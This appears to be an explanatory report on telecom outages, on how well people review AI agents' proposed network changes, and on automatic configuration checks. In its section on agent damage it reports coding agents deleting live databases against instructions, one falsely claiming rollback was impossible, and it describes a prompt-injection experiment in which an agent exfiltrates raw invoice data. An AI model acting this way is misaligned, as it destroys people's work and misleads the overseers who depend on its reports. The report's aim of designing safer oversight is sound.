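The outage at Rogers, a Canadian operator, began before five in the morning on 8 July 2022 and lasted about 26 hours. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' report for the Canadian regulator, staff were tidying the configuration of the distribution routers, which sit between customers and the core of the network. They deleted a filter that limited which routes these routers announced to the core. The distribution routers then flooded the core routers with routing information. Rogers had not limited how much the core routers would accept, and the core routers began to crash within two minutes.

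More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone and internet service, and a large proportion could not reach 911. The radio towers were still working, so many phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another company's network for emergency calls.

The engineers could not log in to the failed routers because their management network ran over the same core. The network operations centre had no backup link through another provider, and most of the staff had Rogers phones. It took them two hours and seven minutes to get to the operations centre. Nearly five hours into the outage, Rogers was sending out SIM cards from rival operators so its staff could talk to one another. The engineers had no error logs from the crashed routers at first, and they had made several changes that night, so they did not know which to undo. They concentrated on the core routers, where the symptoms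 were, and took about 14 hours to trace the cause to the distribution routers.

Facebook had a similar outage on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone that joins the company's data centres took down every connection in it. Facebook's name servers, which supply the addresses of its sites to other computers, could no longer reach the data centres and withdrew their own routes from the internet. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could reach them. As with AT&T's protect mode, an automatic response to a fault cut off users everywhere. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours. Facebook does not connect emergency calls, so its outage did not block 911 calls as AT&T's did.

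The next day, operators on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) examined Facebook's explanation. The company wrote that its engineers could not get into the data centres by their normal means, and that losing the name servers had broken many of the tools they would have used to investigate. The out-of-band network, a separate path kept for emergencies, had also failed.

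A mistake can also cut off an agent before it sends the rollback command, if the agent runs in a distant data centre and reaches the routers over the network it manages. A confirmed commit avoids this problem because the router rolls back by itself. Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on its core or distribution routers, although Xona Partners found it unclear whether this would have helped on the distribution routers.

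### Checks that gave false assurance

Rogers did assess the risk of its change. The deletion was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, and the company had rated the first phase "High". Because earlier changes had succeeded, an algorithm lowered the rating to "Medium" for later ones and to "Low" for the one that caused the outage. With a "Low" rating, staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or give it extra scrutiny. Xona Partners judged that a change of this type should have been rated high risk regardless of earlier successes.

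Five successful phases are weak evidence that the next will succeed, even if all the phases are alike. A type of change that fails one time in five will still succeed five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These phases also differed from one another. Removing a routing filter can overload a core router, and the success of a different update does not reduce that risk. An operator that gives an agent more authority after a run of good results follows the same logic as Rogers's algorithm, unless the run is long and the new task resembles the old ones.

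Optus and Nokia made a related mistake without any algorithm. Nokia classified the firewall work as urgent and "no impact", a combination that Schott considered unjustified, and this rating allowed the work to skip a deeper engineering review. In both cases the rating determined how much checking followed, so an error in the rating removed the checks that might have exposed it. The same could happen with an agent that rates the risk of its own proposals and sends only the risky ones to a person.

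Facebook's systems were supposed to prevent this sort of accident by auditing commands and blocking dangerous ones, but a bug in the audit tool let the command through. When Communications of the ACM later asked about the tool, a company spokesman said Facebook had nothing to add to its published account. The command, the tool and the bug all remain unidentified, so outsiders can't tell whether the audit would have missed only one unusual command or a whole class of them. An operator that relies on an automatic check to restrain an agent should test the check with commands it ought to reject.

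### A false statement that becomes a premise

The Optus error was made weeks before it blocked any calls. An engineer planning the upgrade assumed that the firewall had to be isolated from traffic and chose to isolate it "to err on the side of caution", although none of the six previous upgrades in the programme had needed it. The engineer checked with a colleague and approved the plan. The resulting request to Nokia specified locking the gateway but did not clearly specify diverting the traffic. Nokia picked a 2022 procedure that left out the diversion, even though it had a newer one. The work passed three peer reviews. When the alert came, it could be explained as a harmless result of the planned work.

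A group of agents can go wrong in the same way. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes network repair as a closed loop that detects an anomaly, finds its root cause and resolves it. Suppose a different agent handles each stage for the failing link between two cities. The first agent reads an hour-old measurement and writes "the other path has spare capacity". The next agent gets this sentence without the time of the measurement and drafts a change that moves the traffic. A third checks that the commands are valid and match the plan, and approves them. Only the first agent made a mistake, but all three appear to have agreed on the change.

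If three stages are each right 95% of the time and no stage corrects another, all three are right about 86% of the time (0.95³). Adding reviewers helps less if they share a source. When two independent reviewers each catch 80% of errors, only 4% of errors get past both. But if both rely on the same false summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second reviewer may add almost nothing.

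Giving every agent the raw data is one remedy, but it can make the model fail or process far more text than it needs. Gajjar and Shah (2026), in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, tried it with a system that validates radio networks from their logs. When they put all the logs and measurements into the model's input, it produced no valid predictions. When the model retrieved unfiltered logs as it needed them, it was accurate but used more than 1.6 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Using software to filter and structure the data first kept the accuracy and cut token use by about 81%. Some condensing is therefore hard to avoid, but each condensed report can introduce a wrong fact or omit a qualification. If the report keeps the time and source of each fact, an agent can at least repeat the measurement that matters most before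 it makes a change.

An agent's position in the network also affects how far its errors spread. Gajjar and Shah want a language model to coordinate the small, specialised programs that run radio networks today, partly because they argue that these programs work against one another. For example, one may try to save energy while another schedules as much traffic as it can. A coordinating model would settle such conflicts by rewriting the programs' goals and limits. Its errors would also affect much more of the network than those of any program beneath it, since one mistake about the network's state could alter the goals of them all. Gajjar and Shah accept that hallucination in a critical system is a serious objection and call for research into checking the model's output with formal logic.

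### Damage that agents have already done

Coding agents have had access to live databases and cloud services for longer than most network agents have had access to routers, and some have caused serious damage. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose tools build applications from written instructions. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database. It then wrongly reported that a rollback could not recover the data. Lemkin was able to restore the data, but the false report could have led him to give up on it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

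The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December to a tool that cloud customers use to examine their costs. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Kiro hallucinated. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the damage, but the agent chose to delete the environment, and an engineer with the same permissions might well have chosen something less drastic.

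Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and backups recovered only part of the data. Deleting a test database is often sensible, so a reviewer who looked only at the command might have approved it without noticing that it would run in production. Similarly, a command that is harmless on a laboratory router can disconnect a city when run on a live one.

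An agent can act so fast that a person has little time to intervene. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, described an agent in the programming tool Cursor that erased a company's database in nine seconds. Somebody watching the screen would have had nine seconds to read the command, understand it and stop it. An agent can also quickly destroy work that took far longer to produce. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season, erasing months of work.

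*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that control what agents can access, so it has an interest in a long list, and the count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many agents were in use. In the cases above, excessive access is more common than hallucination. A model with read-only access to a database can't damage it, even if the model hallucinates.

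None of these incidents is a telecom outage that investigators have traced to a hallucination. Even if no such outage had ever become public, that would be weak evidence of safety. The FCC presumes that companies' outage reports are confidential, and the public version of the Rogers report has many redactions. If an engineer pastes a model's invented setting into a router and commits it, investigators may well record a human configuration error. Operators have also given agents few chances to cause an outage by themselves, because most automation is still at Levels 2 and 3. A lack of outages under those conditions would be some evidence that restricting agents works, but little evidence of how they would behave with authority to commit changes to a core network.

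## How well do people catch a model's errors before approving them?

If an agent can propose changes but not commit them, the network's safety depends on whether the person with commit authority notices the bad ones. In the estimate of expected harm, p × (1 − c) × N × T, much of the catch rate, c, comes from that person. In experiments published in 2026, the share of wrong actions that reviewers stopped ranged from one in seven to three in four. The reviewers were volunteers, paid testers and programmers who judged office tasks and code, so these rates are only a rough guide to what a network engineer would catch. The experiments are more useful for showing why reviewers miss errors.

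### Four ways to ask for approval

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the approval screen affects whether reviewers catch errors in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An attacker's instructions, hidden in a vendor's note, lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows that tool and that recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the raw rows that went into it and to the user's instruction to send only totals.

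A network change can also be unsafe because of what the agent did before it. Taking a link down for maintenance does no harm while the backup link works, but it can cut off a city if the agent shut down the backup six steps earlier.

The team recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each one of four screens. The plain prompt had only a short description of the action. The detailed prompt added the exact command, including the file and the recipient. The log added the user's original instructions and a full chronological history of the agent's actions. The consequence summary contained the same facts as the log, but a statement just above the buttons combined the relevant ones: the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the user's rule.

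Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in all. The workload scores come from a questionnaire the volunteers filled in afterwards, and a higher score means more demanding work.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
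| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt. Rearranging the same facts into a summary lowered them by another 8.3 points, from 39 requests in 120 to 29. With only 20 people per screen, this further drop could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. They did not preregister their analysis, and they call it exploratory.

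Reviewers with more information also approved fewer safe requests, so some of the gain may come from general suspicion. But suspicion can't explain most of it, because approvals of unsafe requests were 30.8 points lower with the summary than with the plain prompt, while approvals of safe requests were only 5.8 points lower.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the summary worked no better than the log, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files. The sample is small, but the weakness matters for networks, where faults often result from settings on several devices.

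A network engineer might do better than these volunteers, who judged requests about email, calendars, documents and purchasing and had nothing to lose from a bad decision. An engineer knows the equipment and has to deal with the outage. But the engineer's task may also be harder. In the experiment, an attacker's planted instructions caused the unsafe requests, and the log contained the evidence against them. When a model hallucinates or relies on an hour-old measurement, the evidence may not be on the screen. The experiment's summaries were also always accurate. Some real summaries would leave out the problem, because the software that would have to produce them recognised only 107 of 120 violations in a separate test.

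### A thousand proposals

If an agent drafts 1,000 configuration changes and 50 are wrong, reviewers who perform as Hossain's volunteers did with the log would approve 32.5% of the wrong changes, or about 16. They would also refuse 12.5% of the 950 right ones, or about 119. With the plain prompt, reviewers would approve about 28 wrong changes and refuse 79 right ones. With the summary, they would approve 12 wrong changes and refuse 135 right ones.

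Review with the log therefore cuts the share of applied changes that are wrong from 5% to about 1.9%. But nearly four in five refusals are mistakes, because correct changes are so much more common than wrong ones. Someone has to recheck each refused change. Reviewers who learn that most of their refusals were mistaken also have a reason to refuse less often, which would let more wrong changes through.

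### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe. A network engineer might see one wrong proposal in twenty, or one in a hundred if the agent is good. Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image or a letter among similar ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did.

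*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of searches for rare and common targets, from 29 publications. Rarity had no significant effect on searchers' ability to tell a target from everything else (their sensitivity), but they wanted much more evidence before reporting a target (their criterion) when targets were rare. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The shift in criterion was larger when researchers told people after every image whether they had been right, probably because this feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average.

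The same theory gives an idea of what a shift in criterion would do to the thousand proposals. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(share of wrong changes refused) − z(share of right changes refused)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For the log, this is z(0.675) − z(0.125) = 0.45 + 1.15 = 1.60. Suppose that reviewers keep this sensitivity but become reluctant to refuse, and turn down only 3% of right changes. Since z(0.03) is −1.88, the position for wrong changes becomes −1.88 + 1.60 = −0.28, which corresponds to a catch rate of 39%. About 30 of the 50 wrong changes now pass instead of 16, while mistaken refusals fall from 119 to about 28. A manager who hears mainly about needless refusals would think that review had improved.

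This calculation is only an illustration, because reading a configuration is different from searching an image. The closest test with a rare error is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, a coding agent that could ask them to approve each command. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

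Those rates are far below the 45% of unsafe requests that Hossain's volunteers refused with a plain prompt. Rarity may explain part of the gap, but the tasks and the people also differed. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a project had been destroyed. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if careful engineers caught four times as many as the testers, they would still approve nearly half of these commands, which were meant to be obviously dangerous.

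### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained it largely through attention. People check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their attention, and both experts and beginners are susceptible. An engineer dealing with a failing link and a queue of alarms at two in the morning may therefore approve a model's plausible fix without checking it enough.

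The bias also affects what a reviewer looks for. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), a clinician who trusts an AI system is unlikely to find something the system left out. Partial repairs create the same risk in a network, because a reviewer who confirms the faults on an agent's list may never look for the ones the agent missed.

Repeated approval requests make people less likely to catch errors. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. A clearer sign is that 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Network engineers who are asked to approve every action may do the same.

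Checking is tiring partly because it adds to the original work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found in an experiment that AI assistance increased programmers' workload when they tried to understand code. They still had to understand the code themselves and then compare the assistant's explanation with their own. The added load was about the same for short and long programs, and experience did not reduce it. Similarly, a network engineer who reviews an agent's diagnosis properly has to work out what is wrong with the network as well as read what the agent wrote.

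People under time pressure cut back on review, which is work that nobody sees. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they watched an agent more or less closely depending on risk, complexity, trust and the time available. Several skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. Hossain's volunteers took more than twice as long with the log as with the plain prompt, so a hurried reviewer is likely to skip the log, even though it would help most.

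### Checks that could not have found the error

Reviewers can also work hard and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with usable results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

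One task involved adding up a customer's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this error. To find it, a participant had to read the code closely or test an approved charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those their checks were generic, such as repeating an example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these the test produced evidence of the defect. They overlooked what the evidence meant in five of the 35 cases and failed to repair the defect in another four, which leaves 26 repaired. Two participants found and repaired a defect without such a test, bringing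 the total to 28.

A check is useful only if it would fail when the proposal is wrong. A network engineer might send a test packet across a new connection and conclude from its arrival that the change works. But the packet can arrive even if the agent left out the rule that should choose between two links.

The time people spent on a task was a better sign of success than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so a minimum review time would not necessarily raise the catch rate. The detection rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how well people review code.

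Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that an obvious failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the decline may be less steep than it looks. If the effect is real, an engineer who has just rolled back an agent's mistake will read the next proposal carefully and may relax once that one proves correct.

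### A clearer account can create false confidence

Agents often provide a record of their steps so that people can follow what they did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these records. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used an agent that searches the web.

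In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed the estimate. The record contained the missing fact, along with a great deal of repetitive text.

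The second study compared three shorter formats. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the comparison is rough, but the participants' explanations suggest a cause. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, although a reasonable process can still include a wrong price or, in a network, an outdated measurement.

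For the third study, the team built an interface that combined the list with links to the evidence. Correct judgements rose only from 35 to 37 out of 48 (72.9% to 77.1%). Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of seven instead of 3.6.

The green tick marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had recorded it as complete, even falsely. In Hossain's experiment, the summary drew on an independent record of events, and reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the summary than with the log. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the summary made the difference. Still, an approval screen that only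 restates an agent's claims gives the reviewer little to check them against.

Hallucinated text is also hard to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A model can produce both even when it is wrong. In one of the router tests, for example, an agent replaced the requested addresses with its own. A reviewer could have caught the error only by comparing the finished configuration with the original request.

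### Losing the skill to check

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work takes away the practice that keeps operators skilled, yet leaves them responsible for the rare cases the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. For example, an engineer who hasn't written a routing policy for two years may still have to judge one during an outage.

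Programming skill seems to matter. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who rated themselves as beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An operator therefore shouldn't expect someone who is good at using agents but knows little about routing to review routing changes well.

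At ShowNet, the trade-fair network, one junior engineer set up a switch by asking the chatbot about each command, over 42 exchanges. This could be a good way to learn, since the engineer had to enter the commands. But engineers who learn this way might never have to work without the model whose errors they are supposed to catch. The ratings that Nakamura and Eguchi collected can't show which outcome is more likely. Of the answers they rated, junior engineers found 69.8% helpful, almost the same share as the operations staff, but the groups asked different questions, and nobody independently checked which answers were wrong.

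Nobody seems to have planted errors in a model's router configurations and counted how many of them network engineers caught. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found fairly strong evidence on assistants that read data and diagnose faults, and much less on agents that change configurations. There also appears to be no long-term study of the people who supervise such agents. The experiments above lasted from minutes to a few hours, so they can't show how well an engineer checks proposals after a year in which nearly all of them were right.

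### Review designs that help

The best-supported improvement is to show the reviewer more than the next command. For the failing link between two cities, a good approval screen would show the original request, the exact commands, the devices they affect, and the expected result, which is that traffic will move to the other path. It would also show that this path was at 40% capacity an hour ago. The age of that measurement would give the engineer a reason to check a current graph. The screen should also list what the agent assumed and what it could not find out. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors.

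These facts should come from the network and from a record of the agent's commands, with links so that the engineer can check them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes an automatic reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a bad action. A person usually needs some explanation to understand a proposal, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For a risky change, the screen could first show the symptoms and the current state of the network, then reveal the agent's diagnosis after the engineer has written one down. This would take longer, and the experiments here did not test it.

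Asking less often should also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. These figures don't measure how many errors people catch, since users may reject a plan simply because they dislike the approach, but they do suggest that people engage more with substantial decisions. Approving a plan is not enough by itself, because the agent may depart from it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview of the plan, followed by a separate confirmation for any step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. On a network, an operator could approve a maintenance plan once and then confirm the command that takes down the last working link.

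*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists forced delays, video recording and real-time feedback about unsearched areas among the measures that failed to remove people's tendency in visual search to miss targets more often when they are rare. The evidence on adding a second searcher is mixed. A second engineer can help with a network change if they work from different evidence, but the upgrade that blocked emergency calls at Optus had passed three peer reviews. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend training people to notice fatigue, rotating reviewers and preserving their practical skills. They offer no trial of these measures, although the drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test is a good reason to keep review shifts short.

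A more promising method is to plant known errors among the real cases. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. In an experiment with 102 students, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets, with feedback after each one, helped people find rare real targets. Later experiments linked this benefit to how common targets seemed to be. The benefit also depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. Planting errors may not work better than other precautions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

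Errors planted in a network model's proposals would have to resemble its real mistakes, such as an altered address, an outdated measurement or a repair that misses one of several faults. The system would also have to keep these proposals from reaching the live network even if a reviewer approved them. Planting errors would keep reviewers alert and give the operator its own estimate of c. If engineers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 45% and 75%.

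## What can be checked automatically before a change is applied?

Software can check the thousandth proposed change as thoroughly as the first, which few engineers can do. But it only finds errors that break a rule someone has given it, so the share of errors it catches depends on how completely those rules describe what the engineer wants.

Suppose an attacker has taken over a university server at 10.0.5.20, and an engineer asks a model to stop the server from sending anything to the internet. The model has to add a rule to an access control list (ACL), a list of rules on a router interface. The router compares each packet with the rules from the top down and applies the first one that matches. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides such a rule into five parts: source, destination, protocol and port, an optional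 time range, and an action (permit or deny). A correct rule for a Cisco router would be `deny ip host 10.0.5.20 any`, in which "ip" covers every protocol and "any" covers every destination.

Ding and colleagues built Xumi, a system that uses a model to turn requests into ACL rules. In their experiments, models sometimes invented a list of port numbers when a request covered all ports. They also sometimes limited a rule to TCP, one of the two main protocols for carrying data, when the request covered all traffic. This apparently happened because the earlier requests had all concerned TCP. A model that made this mistake with the server would write `deny tcp host 10.0.5.20 any`, and the attacker could still send out stolen data over UDP, the other main protocol.

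### Syntax

A syntax checker compares a configuration with the grammar of the device's language. It catches misspelt commands, missing brackets and letters where a number belongs. It accepts the faulty server rule, because `deny tcp` is a valid command.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) shows that a configuration can have valid syntax and still be wrong. In its tests, GPT-4o configured a small data-centre network. Only a third of the outputs had valid syntax at first, but sending a syntax checker's error messages back to the model corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds. With only the checker to help, however, the model produced no correct configurations, because it had no information about the actual network and hallucinated on every input. Retrieving the relevant settings raised accuracy to 46%, and having the model first describe those settings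 in ordinary language raised it to 77%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better at every stage, but a syntax checker still doesn't compare a configuration with the actual network.

### Checks against the request

A slightly stronger test compares the proposal with what the engineer asked for. Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, look for "intrinsic checks", which are cheap tests that every correct answer must pass:

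P(x, y) ⟹ Q(x, y, s)

Here P means that y is a correct answer to request x, and Q is the test, which may also use the network's state, s. An answer that fails the test is wrong, but a wrong answer can also pass.

When a model translates a request into formal rules, a 49-line test can check that every address and place name in the output appears in the request and that the number of rules roughly matches the number of clauses. This would catch a model that blocked a server nobody had mentioned or ignored half of a two-part request. But it would pass `deny tcp host 10.0.5.20 any` even if the request was to allow that traffic, because the address is right and there is one rule for one clause.

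Masood and Nofal measured the share of accepted answers that were still wrong. It was zero for a check that finds contradictory requirements, 5.6% for the translation check, and 14.4% to 30.0% for a check on summaries of log messages. The log check tested only whether a summary could regenerate the original message, and a vague summary with too many blanks can pass. The answers came from seven small models with one to eight billion parameters. A stronger model would make fewer errors, so fewer would probably remain among the accepted answers.

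Some tasks have no such check. In multiple-choice questions about telecoms, every option is well formed, so identifying the right one requires outside knowledge. Masood and Nofal's system scored 78.2% on these questions, while GPT-5.5 alone scored 84.2%.

### Checks against standing policies

A proposal can match the request and still break a policy that the engineer has forgotten. For example, an engineer may ask to let one computer reach a file server without noticing that the computer is in a dormitory and that a standing policy blocks all dormitories. *NetInspector* (Zhang, Hu and Gu, 2026) found that models often miss such conflicts because they don't reliably work out which groups a computer belongs to or which path its traffic takes.

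The NetInspector system makes the model look up these facts. Its six tools list the members of a group, find the shortest path between two points, find the security devices on a path, retrieve the access rule that applies, retrieve bandwidth limits and compare time windows. The model must call at least one tool before it can declare a proposal safe or in conflict. Before these checks, a filter removes the policies that share no group, host or service with the proposal, which cuts comparisons by about 90%.

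The team tested five models on 2,224 synthetic cases, of which 437 contained a violation.

| Model | Violations missed with a simple prompt | Violations missed with NetInspector | False alarms with a simple prompt | False alarms with NetInspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 (39%) | 19 (4%) | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 133 (30%) | 53 (12%) | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 146 (33%) | 66 (15%) | 11 | 56 |
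| Qwen3-8B | 131 (30%) | 84 (19%) | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 (16%) | 116 (27%) | 573 | 83 |

The paper's headline miss rate of about 3% is slightly lower than the rate in the best row. The paper compares this with 35–48% for older software, but its abstract gives the same range for fine-tuned language models, so the breakdown by model is a safer guide. All five models had the same tools and facts, yet with NetInspector the worst missed six times as many violations as the best. Accurate facts help a great deal, but here a language model still gives the verdict and can reason badly from them. Zhang, Hu and Gu expect higher miss rates on production networks than on their synthetic cases.

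### How a network verifier works

A network verifier gives its verdict by calculating how traffic would flow. Batfish, a widely used open-source verifier, works in three steps:

1. It reads the configuration file of every device and translates the different vendors' languages into one common model.
2. It simulates the routing protocols. The simulated routers exchange routes until nothing changes any more, which gives each router a forwarding table that lists where it would send packets for each destination.
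3. It follows packets through these tables and the access lists, and compares where they end up with the rules.

*Proposal of an Automatic Verification Method for Network Configuration Model* (2025) describes Batfish's original design, which expressed the configurations in Datalog, a logic language, and derived the forwarding behaviour from that. Batfish's developers later replaced Datalog, but the steps are much the same.

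A verifier works with sets of packets because the addresses, ports and protocol in a packet's header take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, too many to test one at a time. To test whether the server is isolated, it starts with the set of all packets from 10.0.5.20 to outside addresses. At each router, it removes the packets that the access list denies and sends the rest on to the next router. If the set is empty before it reaches the internet, the server is isolated. `deny ip` removes every packet, but `deny tcp` leaves the UDP packets, and the verifier reports one of them as a counterexample. A reachability test uses the same calculation to confirm that wanted traffic, such as that of the other servers, still arrives.

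The verifier can also catch a correct rule that is missing from a router that needs it. Suppose the university has two border routers, B and C, and normally sends all its traffic through B. If the model adds the rule only to B, the server is isolated until B's link fails, and then its traffic leaves through C. Ding and colleagues point out that a "deny" rule has to be on at least one interface along every possible path.

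To find this error, the verifier has to consider the failure as well as the normal state. With 100 links, there are 100 ways for one to fail, 4,950 for two and 161,700 for three. A symbolic verifier avoids simulating each case by treating the state of every link as an unknown and using a mathematical solver to check whether any combination breaks the rule. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) gives this as the main reason to model the network rather than run the actual router software, which shows only one state at a time.

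### Where verifiers fail

A verifier's answers are only as reliable as its model of the network, which experts have to write by hand. Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever cite a survey in which network operators' most common reason for not using verifiers was the lack of support for the protocols and features they run. If the university's border routers use an unsupported feature to select traffic, a verifier may not be able to give a reliable answer about the server.

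An inaccurate model of router behaviour is more dangerous than no model because a verifier that relies on it can approve a bad change. Router software departs from the published standards, and its behaviour can change even between minor releases. For example, the standard for one method of sharing routes inside a large network specifies an order for comparing two properties of competing routes, but FRRouting, a widely used open-source routing program, uses the opposite order. A verifier that followed the standard could therefore predict the wrong path for routers running FRRouting.

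Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever have coding agents extend the verifier. One agent edits the code and must correct it whenever the verifier's output differs from the routes supplied by a trusted reference. A second agent looks for new cases that might break the code. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each added three missing features for $19 to $42 per feature, and the finished verifiers matched the reference on every test. But in several runs, a version that had passed all the existing tests failed new ones, so passing the final tests does not prove that a verifier is correct. Batfish was the reference for two of the three features, so the new code could have inherited any errors in Batfish's model.

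Even with a perfect model, a verifier can check only the rules it has been given. Suppose the university's fire alarms send their alerts to an outside monitoring company through the server at 10.0.5.20. If no rule requires the alerts to get out, the verifier correctly reports that the server is isolated and approves the change. In the Cornetto benchmark, researchers could take their rules from the undamaged network, but an operator making a deliberate change needs to know which old behaviours to keep.

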